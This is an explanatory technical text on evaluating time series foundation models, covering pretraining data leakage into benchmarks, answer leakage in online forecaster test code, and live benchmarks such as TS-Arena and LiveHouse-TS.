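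Meyer and colleagues put the average advantage at 8, 15 and 29 percentage points for short, medium and long horizons, but they averaged over only the four datasets with results at all three. Over all nine datasets, the short-horizon advantage is about 3 points. One result on M_DENSE also inflates the long-horizon figure. The large retrained model did much worse there than the seasonal naive rule, but the base model did not, so the result looks more like a failed training run than the effect of missing data. Without this result and the duplicated figures, the long-horizon advantage is about 19 points.

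The comparison is also weak because the two versions' training collections differed in more than the removed dataset, and there was only one training run of each size. Removing a dataset also removes its sensors' earlier history, so the original model may have benefited from learning how Seattle's traffic usually behaves, without memorizing any test values.

### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

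A more precise measurement requires test series known to be in a released model's training data, and similar series that are not. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found both in US rainfall records. Chronos's training data include daily readings from one group of US rain gauges, but not from others in the same national network.

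They took 300 windows of 576 days from each group, all from 2010–2014, and used the first 512 days as context and the last 64 as the forecast horizon. For the first group, they compared every daily value with the released training files. All but one window matched exactly, and they dropped that one. The gauges in the second group were typically 39 km from the nearest gauge in the training data.

Chronos converts each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and forecasts a probability for each possible token. Its error can therefore be measured by the cross-entropy,

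$$\text{CE}=-\sum_{i}\log p(\text{observed token}_i),$$

which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to what actually happened. The table gives the average for four sizes of Chronos:

| Parameters | In training data, 2010–2014 | Not in training data, 2010–2014 | Not in training data, from June 2024 | Largest plausible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 141.4 | 136.9 | 126.7 | 5.2% |
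| 46 million | 139.7 | 134.7 | 124.4 | 4.8% |
| 201 million | 133.3 | 128.7 | 119.1 | 4.9% |
| 709 million | 130.7 | 126.3 | 116.7 | 5.0% |

The first column of errors is higher than the second for every model, because the gauges in the training data happen to have rainfall that is harder to forecast. If training on a gauge made it easier to forecast, the first column would be lower. Yang and colleagues adjusted for the difference in difficulty using a measure that needs no model, the average rain in the horizon divided by the average day-to-day change in the context. For the model with 46 million parameters, the adjustment reduced the gap from 5.0 to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 12.9. The lower end is the largest advantage from training consistent with the interval, and equals 4.8% of the second group's cross-entropy (6.5/134.7).

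A forecaster with an advantage of that size would assign about 10% more probability to the observed values. Allowing for storms that reach several gauges at once raises the limit to 5.2–5.7%. The study would reliably have detected only an effect of 11.5% or more, so it could easily have missed a small one.

Five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families served as a check because their published lists of training data do not include these gauges. All five also forecast the first group less accurately. Relative to these models, Chronos had a 1.2% advantage on the gauges it had trained on, but the interval includes zero and extends up to 5.8%.

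### Why not compare old data with new?

Only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be absent from its training. But comparing a model's error on leaked data with its error on newer data can mix the effect of leakage with that of drift, as the rain gauges show. The second and third columns give errors for the same gauges over two periods. Neither period was in the training data, but every model did better on the newer one. For the model with 46 million parameters, the difference is 10.2, about twice the gap between the two groups of gauges. The pattern of rainfall had changed enough for a simple statistic to distinguish the periods without a forecaster.

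Other data may be more stable. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) compared scores from two time periods for two pretrained forecasters whose documented training data rule out leakage in either period. The scores differed by less than 2% between periods; Moirai 2.0's went from 0.691 to 0.696. On data like these, a much larger change in another model's score would be a reason to suspect leakage, but only because the two clean models' similar scores show that the periods were about equally difficult.

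### What the rain gauges leave open

The result covers one variable and one model family. Yang and colleagues could not repeat the test on electricity data because they could not use the original archive to recreate the version in the training files.

The test also provides little evidence about indirect leakage. Rainfall at gauges outside the training data had a median correlation of 0.63 with rainfall at the most similar nearby gauge in the training data, so what the model learned about the same storms could have improved its forecasts for both groups. The limit of about 5% applies only to the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own readings.

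Two standard measures, MASE and weighted quantile loss, could not have detected an advantage from leakage, even a large one. About 73% of the days were dry, so every model's median forecast was zero on most days, and MASE depended almost entirely on how much rain fell. The smallest model had the same MASE as each larger model on at least 97% of the windows. The weighted quantile loss, which divides the quantile loss by the total rainfall, also hardly differed between models.

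### How many repetitions does memorising take?

Yang and colleagues then planted rainfall windows in a training set and continued training six released models on it. Some windows were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and others were blends with another series. Each window appeared 1 to 32 times in the set, and training made ten passes over it, giving 10 to 320 exposures per window. They also scored two of the models after every pass to cover lower exposure counts.

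Training improved the forecasts for all rainfall, so the test was whether planted windows improved more than windows that the model never trained on. The team counted a group of ten as memorised if at least four improved by more than 95% of the unplanted windows did, or if the group's average improvement was clearly higher. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which this happened:

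| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | never | never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 8 | never | never |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | never | 10, but not above |
| Moirai, small | never | never | never |

Pretraining normally involves far fewer exposures. The published training procedure for Chronos implies roughly 550,000 unmixed excerpts from the rain-gauge dataset, each at most 576 days long, drawn from 235 million days of records. Each day appears in about 1.2 excerpts on average, and any particular 576-day window has about a 1 in 551 chance of appearing exactly in training. This would explain why the rain gauges showed no advantage.

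The experiment also made memorising easier than it is in pretraining. Planted copies made up 19% of the training set, and the models trained on them last, so no later data could overwrite them. However, TimesFM's original training went through its data several times, which brings it closer to its threshold. TimesFM was also the only family to respond consistently to near-duplicates and blends, so indirect leakage may matter more for it than for Chronos.

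Repeated copies of a dataset may be a bigger risk than repeated passes over the training data. Chronos with 709 million parameters memorised windows that appeared eight times in the data after a single pass, but not windows that appeared once, even after ten passes. This evidence comes from small groups of different windows, but it gives developers a reason to check whether their collections contain the same dataset under several names.

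The result for Moirai does not necessarily contradict the retraining comparison, in which leakage lowered its errors, because the planted copies were tested only on the small Moirai, which had gained little in that comparison too. The large version, which had gained most, could not be trained stably in this experiment. Training on other data from the same sensors could account for some of its gain, since planting copies tests only whether a model has memorized particular windows.

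### Auditing whole datasets

For most models, outsiders can't check the training files. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead look for leakage in how a model responds to a short period of fine-tuning. The idea is that a model that has already trained on a dataset will improve on it quickly with little change to its parameters. If $\ell_0$ is the loss at the start, $\ell_t$ the loss after t passes and $w_t$ the distance the parameters have moved, the main measure is

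$$a_t=\frac{(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0}{w_t}.$$

An easy dataset can also give a high value, so the audit makes the same measurements on four reference forecasters that have never been pretrained on time series. A logistic regression then turns the differences into a probability of leakage. The threshold for flagging leakage is high enough that none of the clean datasets used for calibration exceed it.

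On 137 datasets and six pretrained models, the audit had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. It was the best of the methods tested, but far too weak to establish whether a model had seen a particular dataset in pretraining. The labels are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues had to infer them from the models' documentation.

The audit classified 97.3% of the combinations of model and dataset as clean when applied to 50 datasets from TIME, which its builders assembled after the six models were released. This is weak evidence that TIME is free of leakage. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean datasets classified as clean and the share of leaked datasets caught. If the audit clears 97% of clean datasets and has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, it catches only about 23% of leaked ones, so it would clear most datasets whether or not they had leaked.

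### Can leakage change a ranking?

Whether leakage could change a ranking depends on how far apart the models are. On fev-bench, the quantile losses of TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 differ by only 0.7%. Suppose a quarter of the tasks had leaked to one of them and lowered its error on those tasks by 5%, about the limit from the rain gauges. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, it would improve by 1.3%, enough to reverse their order. The rain-gauge limit is for cross-entropy, and a 5% change in cross-entropy is not the same as a 5% change in quantile loss, but an effect of roughly this size is too large to ignore when models are so close.

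Chronos-2's 22% lead over TFT, the best of the models trained on each task, is much harder to explain by leakage. If a quarter of the tasks had leaked, leakage would have to have cut the errors on them by about 63% to account for the whole lead. In the Moirai comparison, gains of around 60% or more occurred only for the large model on two traffic datasets. Leakage therefore casts more doubt on the order of the leading pretrained models than on their lead over models trained on each task. This conclusion is provisional, because the rain gauge evidence covers only Chronos, and Meyer and colleagues describe the size of indirect leakage in real pretrained models as largely unknown.

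Kong and colleagues propose that leaderboards list the sources of each model's pretraining data, which would help to exclude known overlaps. Models can also be tested on datasets that none of them has used, but later models may train on those datasets. Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data but requiring every test value to be later than the newest training data of any model in the comparison. This rules out direct and indirect leakage. It also avoids the problem with the rain gauges, because all the models forecast the same new period and any change in difficulty affects them all. Live benchmarks apply this rule by scoring forecasts as new data arrive.

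## How are forecasters tested while new data arrive?

A sequential test, such as a live benchmark, works like rolling-origin evaluation, except that the tester has to wait for the true values before scoring each forecast. Researchers use sequential tests to evaluate forecasters that keep updating their parameters as data come in. They also use them to score pretrained models with fixed parameters on data that did not exist when the models made their forecasts.

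### The answer arrives late

Take an hourly series and a horizon of 24 hours. At hour 100, the model forecasts hours 101 to 124. The true values arrive one at a time, the last of them at hour 124. Until then nobody can compute the forecast's full error, and the model has no complete training pair from hour 100. At hour 124, this much is known about recent forecasts:

| Forecast issued at hour | Hours covered | True values available at hour 124 |
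|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101–124 | 24 |
| 112 | 113–136 | 12 |
| 123 | 124–147 | 1 |
| 124 | 125–148 | 0 |

The newest complete training pair is always H steps old, where H is the forecast horizon, and the series can drift in the meantime. Suppose the level rises by 0.1 an hour and the forecaster learns the level from its training targets. With a 24-hour horizon, the newest complete target is 2.4 below the one it has to forecast, and with a 96-hour horizon the gap grows to 9.6.

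Two well-known self-updating forecasters from 2023, FSNet and OneNet, were updated without this delay. FSNet is a convolutional network that uses the gradients from recent training steps to adjust its filters quickly. OneNet combines two forecasters and shifts weight between them according to their errors. Zhao and Shen (2025) point out in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* that the published code for both trained at each step on the pair from one step earlier. At hour 124, that is the pair from hour 123, whose target covers hours 124 to 147. The next forecast covers hours 125 to 148, so the model has just trained on 23 of the 24 values it must forecast. If the series jumped at hour 130, the model would have trained on the jump six hours before it happened.

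This leakage comes from the test code rather than from pretraining data. Testers can easily overlook it because they are replaying an old record whose values are all already on disk.

### What happened once the delay was respected

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, ran several self-updating forecasters both ways on six datasets. OnlineTCN is a plain convolutional network that takes an ordinary training step on each new pair. The table gives the average MSE, first with answers revealed at once and then with the delay:

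| Forecaster | 1 step | 24 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineTCN | 0.82, 0.75 | 2.28, 3.24 | 2.39, 6.44 |
| FSNet | 0.74, 0.74 | 1.29, 2.95 | 1.50, 7.67 |
| OneNet | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.71, 1.68 | 0.84, 3.29 |

The one-step column (H = 1) is a control. The true value arrives with the next reading, so nothing can leak, and the scores of FSNet and OneNet stay the same when the test is changed to prevent leakage. At 48 steps, that change raises FSNet's error fivefold.

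With the delay, FSNet's average MSE over all horizons rose from 1.179 to 3.785, above OnlineTCN's 3.478. FSNet's average was higher only because of the 48-step forecasts on Electricity, where its MSE was 30.5 against OnlineTCN's 24.2. FSNet still had the lower error in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and horizon, compared with all 18 when the answers leaked. The delay therefore removed much of FSNet's apparent advantage but did not make it generally worse than OnlineTCN.

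Zhang and colleagues' comparison also changes both the delay and the number of updates. With the delay, they let the models train only once every H rounds, so at 48 steps a model made one forty-eighth as many updates. Zhao and Shen kept one update per step in both versions and changed only the age of the training pair. On ETTh2 at 24 steps, both papers give FSNet an MSE of 0.687 with leaked answers. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the delay and the fewer updates together raise it to 6.511. In Zhao and Shen's paper, where FSNet could also use RevIN, the delay alone raises it to 3.079.

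The next table shows Zhao and Shen's published MSE, averaged over five datasets and horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps. ETTh2 and Electricity have the largest errors, so they dominate these averages.

| Forecaster | Never updated | Updated on complete answers | Updated on leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 2.31 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| FSNet | – | 3.35 | 1.76 |
| OneNet | – | 4.11 | 0.83 |

Updating PatchTST appeared to cut its error by 24% when the test leaked answers, but by only 8% when it did not. Removing the leak also moved OneNet from best to worst, which Zhao and Shen attribute to its many parameters, which make it prone to overfit each new training pair. A PatchTST that was never updated beat FSNet and OneNet with delayed updates in all 15 combinations, though its context window was also longer, at 512 values compared with their 60.

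One way to stop the leak is to forecast only once every H steps, so that all the true values for one forecast have arrived before the model makes the next. OneNet's developers tried this, but Zhao and Shen object that real users refresh their forecasts at every step, because forecasts for the near future are usually more accurate.

### Adapting before the answer is known

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, D3A, detects drift by comparing the average of the latest losses with the longer-run average. If the rise is too large to be chance, D3A retrains the model on recent data together with older data to which it adds noise. When the true values arrived late, D3A lowered FSNet's average MSE by 33% and OneNet's by 22%. Part of this reduction may come from the extra training, since the models without D3A could train only every H rounds. The detector also has to wait until all the true values for a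 forecast have arrived.

Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, uses the one thing that is up to date, the current context window. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes one training step on the newest complete pair, which is H steps old. This gives parameters $\theta_{t-H}$.
2. A small network summarises that pair as a vector $c_{t-H}$ of 50 to 200 numbers, and a second network summarises the current context window as $c_t$. The difference, $\delta=c_t-c_{t-H}$, is the estimated drift.
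3. A third network turns δ into two short lists of coefficients, α and β, for each layer, and rescales the layer's weights:
$$\hat\theta_t=(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\odot\theta_{t-H}.$$
4. The model forecasts with $\hat\theta_t$, then discards the rescaling and keeps $\theta_{t-H}$ for the next step.

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own factor. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but α and β together have only 1,024 entries, which keeps the third network small enough to train.

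Proceed needs many examples of drift to learn how drift should change the parameters. Zhao and Shen create them by shuffling the training record, so that the method is also trained on shifts between periods that did not follow one another. They assume that although future conditions may be new, the changes between conditions will resemble those in training.

Compared with models that never update, Proceed lowered the average error by 42.3% for a convolutional network, 10.3% for PatchTST and 12.9% for iTransformer. Most of the convolutional network's improvement comes from updating at all. On Electricity at 24 steps, its MSE was 57.8 when frozen, 6.3 with ordinary updates and 5.9 with Proceed. When Zhao and Shen removed steps 2 and 3, the MSE rose by 4.9% for PatchTST and 7.3% for iTransformer. These increases measure the drift estimate's contribution better than the comparison with frozen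 models does.

In the published results, Proceed's advantage over ordinary updates shrinks as the horizon grows, although one would expect it to increase because the delay gets longer. Averaged over the five datasets, the advantage falls from 8% at 24 steps to 3% at 96 for PatchTST, and from 8% to 6% for iTransformer. Perhaps the current window is less useful for predicting conditions four days ahead than one day ahead.

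A newer method follows the same outline. In *Unmix Drift*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Li, Liu and colleagues (2027) argue that Proceed loses information by compressing everything into one vector before it compares past and present. Their method splits each summary into components (two in practice), compares them one by one, and gives more weight to the component that changed more. It had a lower MSE than Proceed in 44 of 45 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, by 2.7% on average.

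That result depends on which figures for Proceed one uses. Li and colleagues reran Proceed and got an MSE of 6.828 for PatchTST on ETTh2 at 96 steps, where Zhao and Shen had reported 5.555. Unmix Drift beats Zhao and Shen's original Proceed figures in only 28 of the 45 comparisons. The rows for FSNet, OneNet and ordinary updates match Zhao and Shen's to the last digit, so Li and colleagues appear to have rerun only some of the methods. Two runs of the same method can differ by 23%, so an average gain of 2.7% is too small to trust.

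Other methods try to learn from forecasts before all their true values have arrived. For example, by hour 124, half the true values for a 24-hour forecast made at hour 112 are known, and DSOF fills in the rest with the model's own predictions. Zhao and Shen found that adding these partial results helped little and could take up to 96 times the computing time or memory. Adapting from the context window alone can make forecasts worse, as it did for Chronos-2 on San Diego weekends.

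### Three live benchmarks

All of these studies replay old records, so they depend on careful code to keep future data from reaching the forecasters. A live benchmark removes the need to trust that code, provided that forecasts are submitted before the outcomes are known. *TS-ARENA* (2026) presents a live platform for energy data. Impermanent, by Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, follows activity on the software-sharing site GitHub. *LiveHouse-TS*, by Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), covers the widest range of subjects of the three.

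| | TS-Arena | Impermanent | LiveHouse-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 186 series of electricity load, generation and prices | 4 kinds of event in 400 popular repositories | 17 datasets from 11 domains, such as weather, rivers and finance |
| Sampling interval | 15 minutes or 1 hour | 1 hour to 1 month | 1 second to 1 year |
| Horizon | 1 or 3 days | 24 hours, 7 days and longer | Set for each dataset |
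| Models | 20 pretrained, 3 simple rules | 4 pretrained, 5 statistical, 2 simple rules | 8 pretrained, 4 classical |
| Measures | MASE, Elo rating | MASE, CRPS | RMSE, MAPE, CRPS |
| First results | All of 2025, replayed | Up to 12 February 2026 | 10 datasets, June 2026 |

RMSE is the root mean squared error and MAPE the mean absolute percentage error.

**TS-Arena** has the strictest timing. Each day it opens 14 rounds and gives every participant the last 1,000 values of each series. For 15-minute data, participants have 14 minutes to submit, so the round closes before there is a first value to forecast. The platform also stores the data as they stood at each moment. Grid operators often correct their figures later, and a test on corrected data would give models cleaner inputs than a user would have had.

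The first published results don't come from such rounds, however. To fill the platform with data, its builders replayed 2025 and let each model enter only from its release date. This keeps test values out of pretraining, but the forecasts themselves date from after the event. Some of the results were:

| Forecaster | Rounds | Elo rating | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1,289 | 0.732 |
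| TiRex | 3,319 | 1,270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1,150 | 1,263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1,240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 5,090 | 1,214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

A model's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, rises when the model beats another in the same round, and rises more if the opponent has a high rating. On the usual scale, Chronos-2's 367-point lead over the seasonal naive rule means it should win about 89% of their rounds. Its 19-point lead over TiRex means it should win about 53%. Most pretrained models clearly beat the seasonal naive rule, but both versions of VisionTS++, which adapts an image model, did worse than the rule.

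*TS-ARENA* reports 95% intervals of about 90 points either side of each rating. Chronos-2's interval is 183 points wide after 1,488 rounds and Chronos-Bolt's is 182 after 5,090, so the published intervals do not show the narrowing that the paper describes for models with a long history. This may be because the intervals come from replaying the same rounds in random order. That method measures how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds, but not whether a different set of rounds would give the same ranking.

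**Impermanent** counts new issues, pull requests, pushes and stars for each repository, and spaces its forecast dates one horizon apart. These counts are hard to forecast because a new release or a burst of publicity can multiply them overnight. In the first snapshot, the four pretrained models ranked first to fourth. TimesFM 2.5 had a median MASE of 0.609, the other three had 0.757 to 0.789, and the seasonal naive rule, the best of the other methods, had 1.272.

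These values are relative to a rule that always forecasts zero, so anything above 1 is worse than that rule. The median CRPS was 1.055 for TimesFM 2.5 and above 2 for every other model, so no model's quantile forecasts beat the rule in the typical case. Many of the series probably contain long stretches without events, for which zero is an excellent forecast.

The snapshot is also short, with time for only four or five scored dates at each sampling interval. Some forecasts must have been late, because the first monthly date is 1 October 2025 and Chronos-2 became public only in the middle of that month.

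### A reversed ranking in LiveHouse-TS

Among the models compared, Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 have the best CRPS on the static benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. But in June 2026 they were the three worst pretrained models on LiveHouse-TS, which tests models on live data, and TimesFM 2.5 ranked below ARIMA. Moirai 2.0 came first and Toto second. Wen and colleagues conclude that only live testing reveals this kind of robustness.

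The CRPS ranking may have a more mundane explanation. On RMSE, the order is close to the static one, with TimesFM 2.5 first, Chronos-2 second and TiRex third. It is odd for the models with the best point forecasts to have the worst quantile forecasts, and for Toto to rank second on CRPS but last on RMSE, behind even the seasonal naive rule.

LiveHouse-TS converts every model's output to a common format and treats a point forecast as certain if that is all it receives. For a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ, a perfect set of quantiles has a CRPS of about 0.56σ, while a single value at the centre, treated as certain, has a CRPS of 0.80σ, which is 41% higher. If the conversion dropped the quantiles that three of the models produce, those models would rank lower even if their forecasts were perfect. Wen and colleagues do not report that this happened, but their later weekly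 rankings are consistent with it. Over four weeks in July, the lead changed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS, again on CRPS. Publishing the stored quantiles for June would show whether the conversion dropped any.

The same doubt applies to the study's explanation, which attributes the reversal to drift and cites two new measures. One of them, stability, is the standard deviation of a model's daily scores. But if a faulty conversion makes every score 41% higher, it also makes the standard deviation 41% higher, even though the model copes with drift just as it did before. The study also doesn't measure how much the series drifted in June.

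The second measure, improvement, requires repeated forecasts because it measures whether forecasts for one target date get better as the date approaches. Suppose four successive forecasts for next Friday have errors of 8, 6, 7 and 3. The later forecast is better in five of the six possible pairs and worse in one, so the score is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. A score of −1 means steady improvement, and a score near zero means that new data do not consistently improve the model's forecasts.

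### Carbon intensity in nine Nordic zones

*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026), a smaller study, shows more clearly how the kinds of test differ. The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, for the next 96 hours in nine price zones in Norway and Sweden. The study compares Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral with two existing models fitted to each zone, a seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) and GBM, which combines decision trees. Nicolaysen published a timestamped record of the design, the analysis code and the decision rule before running any pretrained model, so the results could not influence those choices.

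There are three tests, each with a different guarantee:

- The 2025 test uses 361 daily forecast dates. Timestral's developer does not disclose its training data, so the model may have trained on the test period.
- The post-release test uses 14 dates from 16 October 2026, the day after Timestral's release. None of the models can have trained on these hours, but Nicolaysen ran the forecasts in November, when the true values were already known.
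- The prospective log has issued a forecast every day since 2 November, a few hours after midnight, with a timestamp. Most of the 96 hours are then still in the future. If a day's run fails, nobody fills it in later.

Only the log is a live test, and Nicolaysen has not analysed it yet. The first two gave these average percentage errors:

| Forecaster | 2025 test | Post-release test |
|---|---|---|
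| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21% | 8.01% |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25% | 8.42% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% |
| GBM | 7.35% | 9.22% |
| SARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% |

The pretrained models were ahead by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points in 2025 and by 0.73 to 1.33 points after the release. Their lead hardly shrank, as one would expect if leakage had not created it. But the evidence is weak, because the fourteen four-day forecasts overlap and contain only about four separate periods. Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that the post-release test could reliably detect only a difference of 2.99 points or more, and therefore reports all six comparisons as "not determined", following a rule fixed beforehand.

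The data had other weaknesses. In one Norwegian zone, the carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams for the whole period, so almost every model had zero error there. In another zone, the existing software had filled in missing values for more than half of the hours, and the test treated the filled-in values as true.

### What live testing costs

Live tests produce results slowly. About 75 daily forecasts would be enough to detect the smallest difference found in 2025, according to the formula in the Nordic study. The log should reach that number in mid-January 2027, three months after Timestral's release and more than a month after Chronos-3 replaced one of the models in the comparison. Collecting 75 monthly forecasts would take over six years.

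The range of data is narrow. TS-Arena covers only energy data, and Impermanent covers only GitHub data. LiveHouse-TS is broader, but its first results leave out 7 of its 17 datasets because observations were sometimes missing. TS-Arena omits electricity generation from coal and gas, which stays at zero for long periods and then spikes, on the grounds that no model could forecast it without information on weather and demand. These omissions remove some of the series most likely to expose weaknesses. The guarantee that models have not trained on the test data is also temporary, because TS-Arena publishes its past rounds every quarter and models released later can train on them.

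Scores from different periods are not comparable, as the rain gauges showed. A leaderboard that compared SARIMA's 7.56% from 2025 with the small Timestral's 8.42% from October 2026 would rank them in the wrong order. TS-Arena's average MASE has this problem because it covers only the last eleven weeks of 2025 for Chronos-2 but the whole year for Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-2 has the highest Elo rating but a worse average MASE than Chronos-Bolt. *TS-ARENA* suggests that this is because larger models fit some series very well and others less well, but the different periods could also explain it.

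TS-Arena's Elo ratings and one of the LiveHouse-TS rankings avoid this by comparing two models only on rounds that both took part in. If one model is withdrawn before another is added, their ratings can be compared only through other models that shared rounds with each of them. That comparison is valid only if those other models were equally strong in both periods, and a drifting series may favour one kind of model one year and another kind the next.
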